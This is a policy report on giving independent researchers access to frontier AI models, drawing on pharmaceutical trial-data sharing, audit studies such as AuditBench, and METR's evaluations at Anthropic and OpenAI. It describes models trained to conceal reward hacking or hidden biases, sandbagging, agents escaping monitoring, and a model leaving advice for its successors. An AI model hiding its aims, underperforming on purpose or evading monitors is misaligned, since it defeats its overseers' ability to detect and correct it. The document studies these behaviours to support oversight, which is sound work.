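Le Noury and colleagues said the interface made the work so slow that in effect only one person could do it, with a colleague helping on ambiguous cases. Instead of reading all 275 forms, they checked 93, which belonged to the 85 patients who had withdrawn from the trial and eight others known to have become suicidal. Even those forms were missing at least 1,000 pages, with no visible pattern.

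The 93 forms contained 50 adverse events that the company's listings had left out, 23 of them in patients on paroxetine. About half of those 23 were psychiatric. The team also reclassified events, because the company had coded some suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". According to The BMJ, the original article had reported five suicidal or self-injurious events with paroxetine, and the reanalysis counted 11.

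Nobody knows how much more the remaining 182 forms would have shown. Patients who drop out of a trial are more likely to have had side effects, so it would be wrong to assume the same rate for the rest. But because of the interface, the team had to decide in advance where the problems were and could check only those places.

The team's independence is open to question too. One member had testified against GSK in court, and a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents for a class action over this trial. The team disclosed this, accepted that people might see them as biased, and followed the company's original plan so that they had fewer choices of their own to make. It is still remarkable that GSK gave them access. The company had agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle American charges, some of which concerned paroxetine, and had publicly promised to be more open, a position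 no AI developer has yet been in.

### What a research body could borrow

The standard agreement is the simplest thing to copy, and it would spare a pooled body from negotiating a separate contract with each developer. CSDR's experience suggests that even willing parties spend months negotiating contracts, and that a common text helps. A common text also lets a scientist combine data from several companies, which 135 of the proposals since 2014 set out to do. That ability would justify considerable compromise on the wording for a body whose main attraction is comparing developers' models.

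Publishing refusals would be nearly as easy. GSK's list of reasons probably embarrassed nobody, and outsiders can see from it that the company withheld 22 studies until it had published on them. If AI developers had to publish similar lists, a research body could show, for example, that one developer had refused every request about training data, without revealing anything about the data. Transluce's plan to report what it asked OpenAI for and what it received is a first step toward this.

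Independent gatekeeping makes YODA credible, but it is harder to apply to frontier AI models. YODA decides mainly on scientific merit, and Clinical Research News' *Johnson & Johnson Invests More Data In YODA Project* (2017) reported that YODA's reviewers read proposals blind. A gatekeeper for frontier models couldn't do that, because it would have to judge whether applicants could be trusted with secrets. It would also need security expertise that a university department doesn't have. The developer might reasonably keep a veto on security grounds. Binding review of every refusal, as in Pfizer's system, would stop the developer from using that veto for other purposes.

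The platforms also show how to divide the costs. Companies prepare the data, and researchers pay nothing at first. Vivli's standard workspace is free for 365 days and then has a daily fee, according to Roche's data statement in *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*. The fee discourages researchers from keeping access they no longer use, which would matter more for scarce AI chips than for data files.

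A policy like Policy 0070 could give researchers access to documents about models, but not to the models themselves. The EMA could publish study reports because companies already had to submit them to get a drug approved. The EU's AI Office has also begun to collect documents from developers, and in principle it could release redacted versions and require developers to justify each deletion. Study 329 suggests that such documents can be surprisingly informative. But the AI Act obliges the office to protect trade secrets, so it would need a policy, and perhaps a change in the law, before it could publish them as the EMA does.

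### Where the comparison breaks down

Shevlane compared model access with health data only in the technique of sending code to the records. That technique works quite well for models, as NDIF shows, but most of what made drug companies willing to share trial data doesn't apply to AI models.

Companies can remove names, dates and places from trial records, which makes the records much less dangerous to patients but leaves them useful to statisticians. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent for a frontier model. The knowledge that would help someone make a weapon is spread through the same weights that researchers want to study, and researchers couldn't use a version without that knowledge to test how well the safeguards contain it.

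Trial data also matter less to a drug company's survival than models do to an AI developer's. A patent usually stops competitors from selling a drug even if they know everything about its trials, but someone who steals a model can start using it the same day, without a factory or a regulator's approval. The pharmaceutical industry's good record, with only two exclusions for conflict or competitive risk at CSDR, is therefore weak evidence of how often AI developers would have reason to refuse access.

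Providing access to a model also takes more ongoing work than sharing trial data. Once a company has cleaned a set of trial records, it can share them with each additional researcher with little extra work. A model has to run on expensive chips for every experiment, and someone at the developer has to keep the old version working.

The most awkward difference between drugs and frontier AI models is how long they stay in use. Patients took part in Study 329 between 1994 and 1998, and the reanalysis still mattered in 2015 because doctors were still prescribing the drug. CSDR's average wait of five and a half months is a nuisance to a medical researcher, but in that time a developer could replace a frontier model before a researcher had run the first experiment on it. YODA's target of 60 days would be tolerable, but YODA meets it most easily for trials already on its platform, because the company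 has no further preparation to do.

A research body could copy this arrangement by agreeing the terms before a model exists. The panel would approve a programme of experiments in advance, the scientists would already have clearance and accounts, and each new model would be added to the list of available models on a fixed date. Drug companies seldom needed to plan so far ahead, because their trial data stayed useful while researchers waited for access.

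## What deep access lets researchers study, and what open models already allow

The Study 329 team needed individual patients' records to check for harms, but not to judge whether the drug worked. AI safety research may divide similarly. Researchers can study some questions with only a good interface or a model that anyone can download, while other questions require a particular developer's model, training records or staff. A research body that could tell the two kinds of question apart could ask developers for less and justify its requests better.

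### The argument that black-box access is not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for deeper access. Its co-authors include Bau, Bucknall and three people from Apollo Research, which would use such access. When they wrote it, no outside audit of a leading closed model was publicly known to have gone beyond black-box access and a limited set of documents.

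Black-box testing can find some of a model's failures but can't rule out others, because nobody can try every prompt. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and gets no dangerous answers. She can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model gives dangerous answers to fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. A service that received 100 million such prompts a day could still produce as many as 100,000 dangerous answers in that time. She also learns almost nothing about how the model responds to unusual prompts, such as one that contains the trigger for a backdoor.

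Gradients make it much faster to search for unusual failures. Suppose a tester wants to know whether changing one word in a 20-word prompt would make the model misbehave. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are two million possible changes, and with black-box access she would have to try them one by one. With gradients, she can estimate the effect of all of them after running the model about once, then test only the most promising. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from methods like this. Researchers developed those attacks on open models and found that they also worked on the closed ones. White-box access is therefore useful, but researchers don't always need it for the model they are worried about.

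A model's internals might also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. A black-box tester can only compare the answers the model gives to many conservative and liberal users. With access to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), she can train a simple classifier to guess a user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though a more powerful classifier might succeed. If hers succeeds, the model may still encode the user's politics without adjusting its answers to them. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

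They also match each evaluation technique to the access it requires. Like Charnock and colleagues, they think outsiders can do white-box work without a copy of the weights, an arrangement they call "de facto white-box" access. This access wouldn't automatically include training data, source code or the developer's internal test results, which they also want auditors to see.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) emphasizes the advantages of black-box access more than Casper and colleagues do. It calls this access the necessary minimum and points out that black-box tests show how a system behaves in practice, whatever its design, and pose less risk to the developer than deeper access does. A body comparing five companies' models would value a test that worked the same way on all of them. The disagreement is fairly small, since the paper also asks when auditors need stronger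 access.

Both papers are about audits. The case for deep access to the newest closed models is weaker for researchers than for auditors, because researchers can often work with older models.

### Hiding a behaviour and seeing who finds it

Researchers can measure the value of access by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what was planted to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its trainers didn't intend, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim.

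With only four teams, even the clearest result would be weak evidence about access. If the only team without a certain tool were also the only team to fail, chance would produce that match one time in four. A team might also fail because its members had less experience. Nobody can repeat the experiment with the same people, because they now know the answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and co-authors, found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or hiding what they can do. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument, at least for such models.

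To get more data, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat the search thousands of times. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One copy quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, while another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained them further not to, using either a milder or a stronger form of that training. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two strengths of concealment training produced 56 models.

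The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under study, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Access needed | Success rate |
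|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper that had the model continue many pieces of raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write the user's side of conversations | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote the start of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of automated tests | Black-box | 30.9% |
| A change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

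The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. They made little difference with models that had learned from conversations and had the milder training, and on average they made results slightly worse when the concealment training was stronger.

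This is evidence, though not decisive, that access to a model's internals isn't always an advantage. Much of the problem came from the agent using its tools badly. The honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up. The agent also often ignored a useful black-box tool, which did little good until a helper program wrote the prompts. A skilled person with several weeks might learn much more from the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that the planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident in ordinary training.

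A better interface also helped in the AuditBench experiment. The investigator's basic tools were roughly what a person has in a chat window. The three most successful tools raised the success rate by 16 to 22 percentage points, and they needed a way to make a model continue raw text, write a user's message or finish an answer that somebody else had started. A developer could offer all of these functions over a research API without revealing any weights or activations.

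### How a behaviour arose in training

AuditBench also suggests a simple use for checkpoints. Many of its models would reveal their secrets before the last round of training but not after it, so a researcher with an earlier checkpoint could sometimes have learned the secret just by asking. She would need only black-box access, but to a checkpoint that the developer would not normally share.

Researchers can do more precise work when they have versions of a model from before and after a round of training. In a 2025 study by Julian Minder and co-authors, an AI agent tried to infer what a model's fine-tuning had been about by comparing its activations before and after, which requires access to both versions. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent was significantly more accurate than methods that used only prompts.

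Researchers need the training records to learn whether training rewarded deception. Some AuditBench models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents, and anyone who read a few of them would have found that behaviour described in plain words. When developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a program scores the results, the records may contain no such description.

If the scoring program rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model could earn the reward by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. A researcher would need access to the scoring program to see that this shortcut was available, and to training transcripts to see whether the model used it.

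Reading a model's reasoning can provide some of this evidence without access to its training. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging and revealed many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Answering a checklist takes a developer very little effort, but evaluators have to rely on the developer to answer honestly.

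This kind of access has since spread. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. This is encouraging for a body that wants to compare developers, because four competitors gave one outside group this much access at about the same time.

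### What a model represents, and how far training can change it

Activations are most useful for suggesting where to look. One AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. When the investigator could only chat with the model, it found this bias in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into features people can interpret. The program identified features related to AI governance and criticism of regulators, so the investigator asked the model about AI policy and found the bias.

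The same tool failed to help the investigator catch a model that cheated on programming tests. It picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles. Researchers still have to form the right hypothesis from the activations and test it by changing the prompt or the model.

Fine-tuning also lets researchers test how much of a model's good behaviour would survive further training. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. A researcher could fine-tune separate copies on ten, 100 and 1,000 such examples and record when each stopped refusing harmful requests. This would show whether dangerous knowledge remained and how much work it would take someone who stole the model to bring it out.

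If the copies kept refusing, she couldn't be sure that the safeguards were strong, because she might have chosen poor training settings. Casper and colleagues say these can take weeks or months to get right. With the developer's own code and settings, she could test the safeguards more fairly. If a developer opened only a fine-tuning interface, its model's safeguards might therefore look stronger than they were.

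### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

Some safety questions are about a company rather than a model. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, models could improve faster than anyone can make them safe. To find out how much of that work AI does now, a researcher needs a developer's data on staffing, computing and test results, including results for models that nobody outside the company has seen.

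Without those figures, outsiders have had to rely largely on what people say about their own work. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants typically thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew that people had misjudged such gains before. That month METR also criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey of Anthropic's own staff, citing the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

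METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much better evidence. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
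- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models and how much computing power it used
- staff numbers, and which people Anthropic credited with particular advances
- spending on AI agents, and the amount of code that teams produced
- internal analyses, surveys and documents on what AI had contributed by itself

METR's team also held about 15 interviews on topics agreed beforehand. Two Anthropic researchers met the team often and spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data, according to passages from METR that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This help probably let a small team study more in eleven weeks, but it also meant that METR relied on Anthropic's employees to find and explain some of the evidence.

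#### The estimate

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

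METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace doubled and the causes simply add up, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. People still direct most of the research and use AI as an assistant.

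In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so the index could exaggerate real progress. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change look bigger. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed data. An evaluator who had left after a week might have settled on one of those earlier views.

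#### What the inside data added

Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included models the company hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says three of these had finished training between July and October. Given the uncertainty, the two estimates are nearly the same, so access to the unreleased models changed the measured speed only a little. The compute records and interviews probably mattered more, because they helped METR work out why Anthropic had sped up.

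Private documents also showed METR how uncertain Anthropic was. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version of its report that the true figure was plausibly above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

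ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence that METR understood the data, but it doesn't independently confirm the conclusions, because both relied on the same records. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. No experiment on an open-weight model could have produced the result, but a research body could test it by running the same study at other companies.

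### What researchers can learn from open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Many safety projects take longer than that, so an international research body could do a lot of useful work on open models without asking developers for access.

AuditBench, for example, used a Meta model that was more than a year old, even though its lead researchers were in Anthropic's fellowship programme and worked with Anthropic staff. Because the model's weights were public, the researchers could alter it as they liked and release all the altered copies, along with the training data, for others to study. Doing the same with Claude would have meant releasing Claude's weights.

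The project still needed some help from inside a developer. The researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet, trained to be helpful but not to refuse requests, to generate conversations that demonstrated the planted behaviours. A research body without access to such a model would have to make its own, perhaps by undoing the refusal training in an open model.

The four-month delay would be more serious for behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. If progress has doubled in speed, four months of progress now equals eight months at the earlier pace. According to the forum post on model access parity, the best internal models may also be three to six months ahead of the public ones. That would put open models seven to ten months behind the models a developer's own staff use.

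Most open-weight models also come without their training data, intermediate checkpoints or scoring programs. The Allen Institute for AI publishes data and checkpoints for its OLMo models, so researchers can use them to study how training changes a model. But these models are less capable than the best open-weight ones.

| Research question | What open models can show | What only the developer can supply |
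|---|---|---|
| How does a behaviour emerge during training? | Typical patterns, if the checkpoints are public or the body trains its own models | When the behaviour appeared in a particular closed model |
| Did training reward deception? | Which kinds of reward can produce deception | The rewards and transcripts from the real training run |
| What do a model's activations reveal? | Which methods find planted behaviours, and on which kinds of model | Whether those methods still work on an unreleased model |
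| How far can fine-tuning alter a model? | A direct answer for each open model, and estimates for similar ones | The answer for a closed model |
| How fast does AI speed up AI research? | Very little | Internal test scores, compute records and interviews |

The body could start with open models and go to a developer once it had a method worth testing. It could then make a narrow request, for example to run a finished deception detector on three checkpoints. That would take less of the developer's time and reveal fewer secrets than an open-ended search. But a narrow request wouldn't work for problems nobody has thought to look for, such as the advice GPT-5.6 Sol left for its successors.

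### Building a model instead of borrowing one

A publicly funded laboratory could avoid negotiating for access by training its own models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes such a laboratory for Europe. The laboratory's scientists would have every checkpoint and training record, and could publish whatever its governments allowed.

An international research body could also run experiments that a company might not pay for. Scientists could train the same model twice with different rewards and see which version became deceptive.

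Europe might have enough chips to build a fairly large model. The seven governments behind EFAI are considering an extra 100 million GPU hours a year. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, which is realistic for an NVIDIA H100, those hours would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 14 times the amount of training compute above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But a single training run using all of it would leave nothing for experiments that year.

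Safety researchers would probably learn more by using the same hours for a hundred smaller models, although some of their findings might not apply to the largest systems. A public laboratory that did reach the frontier would have to guard a dangerous model, and might push companies to move faster. It would still need the same access as a body that built no models to find out how OpenAI had trained its latest model or whether Anthropic's staff were relying on AI that deceived them.

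### Whether enforcement matters more than research

Another objection is that governments already know enough to act and lack only the power to make developers comply. Farrell made a similar complaint about UK AISI's work on Mythos, and METR's work at Anthropic is a more recent example. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, from her reading of the November report, that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the safety policy it wrote for itself. McCandlish says the company will publish its own account of where it stands. METR can disagree publicly but can't make Anthropic slow down.

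For some rules, this objection is largely right. A regulator doesn't need new science to check whether a developer reported a break-in, let evaluators in on time or kept its weights in a locked system. If a government wants to enforce these rules and can afford only one more institution, it should probably hire inspectors before it helps to found an international laboratory.

Other rules would be hard to enforce with existing methods. A law requiring special safeguards once a company had doubled its old pace of progress would be difficult to apply to Anthropic, because METR's estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. A ban on models that hide their aims from testers would need better detection than in AuditBench, where the best automated investigator missed the planted behaviour in about two out of five attempts.

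## What developers will let outsiders publish, and who pays

METR's full report on Anthropic's pace was about 100 pages long, according to ETV Bharat, but Anthropic's redactions kept most of the best evidence out of the public version. An evaluator might accept such redactions if a government reads the full version. A research body would find them harder to accept, because other scientists couldn't check its work.

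Almost everyone accepts that developers may keep some secrets. People disagree about who should decide what counts as a secret, and whether readers should be told that something was left out.

### The promises and the contracts

In his September essay, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", and on 22 September it published seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Assessors would control their findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express.

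An evaluator can have editorial independence and still be unable to publish the evidence for her conclusions. If she concludes that a training run rewarded deception, the developer can leave that conclusion in her report but remove her description of the reward by claiming it is a trade secret. Readers then can't check whether her conclusion is right.

The same October Reuters story cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one source.

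Both companies disputed part of this. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

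Anthropic's reply confirms that it wants the right to approve newcomers, which would include a pooled research body. The rest of the story comes from anonymous sources describing talks that were still changing, but some of the older contract language is public.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. One excerpt requires assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work, anything an unreleased model produces, and the terms of the agreement, so an assessor would need permission even to describe those terms.

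Another excerpt is less restrictive. It lifts confidentiality two years after OpenAI shares the information, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial results from publicly available versions of a model. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

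### The terms evaluators have agreed to

The terms of the 2026 placements vary widely, even at the same company.

| Arrangement | What the developer controls | What the evaluator may say about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI | Public version limited to a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Could not independently disclose the redactions |
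| Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio | Approval before publication | — |
| METR's team at Anthropic | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | May challenge redactions publicly without revealing what they cover |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Redactions for confidentiality, but not because a finding is unfavourable | May explain them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models | May say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

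The summer pilot has the weakest terms for the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to CNA, while everyone else got the summary. Keeping some of the report private was reasonable because METR and Redwood had found ways for agents to escape OpenAI's monitoring, and the details might have helped someone else do the same. But that doesn't explain why METR and Redwood couldn't say what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

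METR's later agreement with Anthropic is the best precedent for a research body. Clubic reports that the two sides fixed the categories of redaction beforehand, so Anthropic can't add more after reading an unfavorable draft. According to NDTV, evaluators in Anthropic's second tier get similar publication rights with less access. A newcomer could ask to start in that tier if Anthropic wasn't ready to give it full access.

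Under an unusual clause in Apollo's agreement, OpenAI attests to what its staff have said. This makes it hard for the company to dismiss a false answer as one employee's mistake, but employees may also say less if they know the company will have to vouch for their answers.

The ban on publishing results from internal-only models would hurt a research body most. Transluce will study at least one such model but can't publish anything about it. If a scientist discovered how an internal-only model had learned to deceive its testers, she couldn't tell her colleagues until she found the same thing in a released model. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act on them but isn't a substitute for scientific review.

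Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that the company can dictate different terms to each assessor. Varying terms also make it harder for a research body to compare developers, because it can compare only the facts that every developer lets it publish. If five developers each withheld a random fifth of the measurements, only about a third would be available for all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The body would do better to agree on one list of publishable measurements with all five before it started.

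METR says that in its early 2026 pilot study of four developers, it first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This order is helpful because a developer negotiates over facts before it has seen how the public report will use them.

### Pressure that isn't in the contract

An evaluator with good publication terms may still hold back. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped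 their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

Their worry was reasonable, because a report that ended all such invitations might do more harm than a slightly gentler one. Because of that worry, a developer can also influence a report without asking for anything. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

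METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that evaluators can criticize a developer without losing access. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its deepest access yet. This is only one case, though, and a developer would find it awkward to drop METR because it is one of the best-known evaluators. A new research body wouldn't have that protection at first.

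### What redaction cost the Anthropic study

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic founder who responded to METR's November report, gave two reasons for redacting so much of it. Details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive, and publishing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing the decision.

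The second reason is serious, because a safety body shouldn't publish a recipe for faster AI development either. But both reasons lead Anthropic to remove the same passages, so an outsider can't tell how much of the redaction was for safety and how much for business. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it another interest in what people read about its progress.

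METR could still publish its headline estimate and say that Anthropic's own public risk report had understated the acceleration, but readers lost most of the evidence for deciding whether METR was right. Someone who thinks METR credited AI with too much of the acceleration would want to see how it separated AI's contribution from those of better data and more staff. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

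An outsider can partly remedy this by reading the unredacted version and judging the cuts. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report against four criteria. Anthropic wrote both reports, but METR was the author in November, so a different group would have had to check those cuts.

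A research body could arrange this by sending a second team to read the full evidence at the developer's office and write its own short verdict, much as Yale commissioned two reviews of Medtronic's data. It could also ask for redactions to expire, since details of a training method that are valuable to a competitor now might be worth very little in three years. The two-year limit in OpenAI's older contract doesn't achieve this because it excludes trade secrets, which are much of what a developer would want to redact.

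### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Publication terms protect the outsiders who write a report, but not the employees who help them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that it did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

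Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next".

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, and said that it forgives good-faith mistakes and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. The Wall Street Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information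 with an outside safety organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its evidence because it regards employment matters as private, and the researchers have an obvious interest in being believed. Mowshowitz says most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those people hadn't seen the evidence either. The three feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but OpenAI included METR among the assessors it announced in November, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

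Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the case will make its staff more careful. An engineer who doesn't know what her former colleagues did wrong can't be sure she isn't doing it too, so the safest course is to tell visitors very little. A researcher who has come to the office to talk openly with staff would lose most of the benefit of being there.

The law gives limited help to an employee who reports a danger to outside researchers. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to people with the right responsibilities inside the company, and an outside research team doesn't clearly belong to either group. METR's October proposal for private interviews would protect employees better, but OpenAI's rules for Apollo give them less protection by involving the company when an employee makes the first approach.

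The research body could ask the developer to publish a short rule for its staff. In it, the developer would list the few subjects staff may not discuss and promise not to fire anyone for an honest mistake about the rest. If the developer did discipline someone over contact with the body, it would have to give that person written reasons. A company that wants to stop real leaks should be able to accept this, since employees can more easily follow a rule they know.

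### Who pays the evaluators

Researchers may also depend on a developer for money. More than 200 researchers had signed the September open letter by October. According to The Straits Times, they ask that evaluators accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings, in addition to the limits on ownership and commercial ties. OpenAI's contracts meet the condition on payment, according to the company's 2025 account of them. OpenAI offered all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or in credits for using its models, and said that it never depended on the results. Some assessors declined the compensation.

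An unconditional fee can still influence an evaluator who hopes for another contract next year. The current evaluators deal with this in different ways.

| Evaluator | Where the money comes from | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Individuals, philanthropies and public bodies, including UK AISI | Access and free use of models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment from OpenAI for the pilot | Computing costs, devices and workspace |
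| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic, directly | Payment for the work |

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* describes METR's funders. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so an evaluator can refuse the industry's money and still grow. But METR uses free tokens from the companies for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to buy tokens or do less work.

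Accenture's position is the most complicated because its joint business group with Anthropic helps large companies adopt Claude, and a harsh report from Faculty could make those services harder to sell. A 2002 US law, passed after the Enron scandal, bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The letter's condition on commercial ties would impose a similar restriction in AI.

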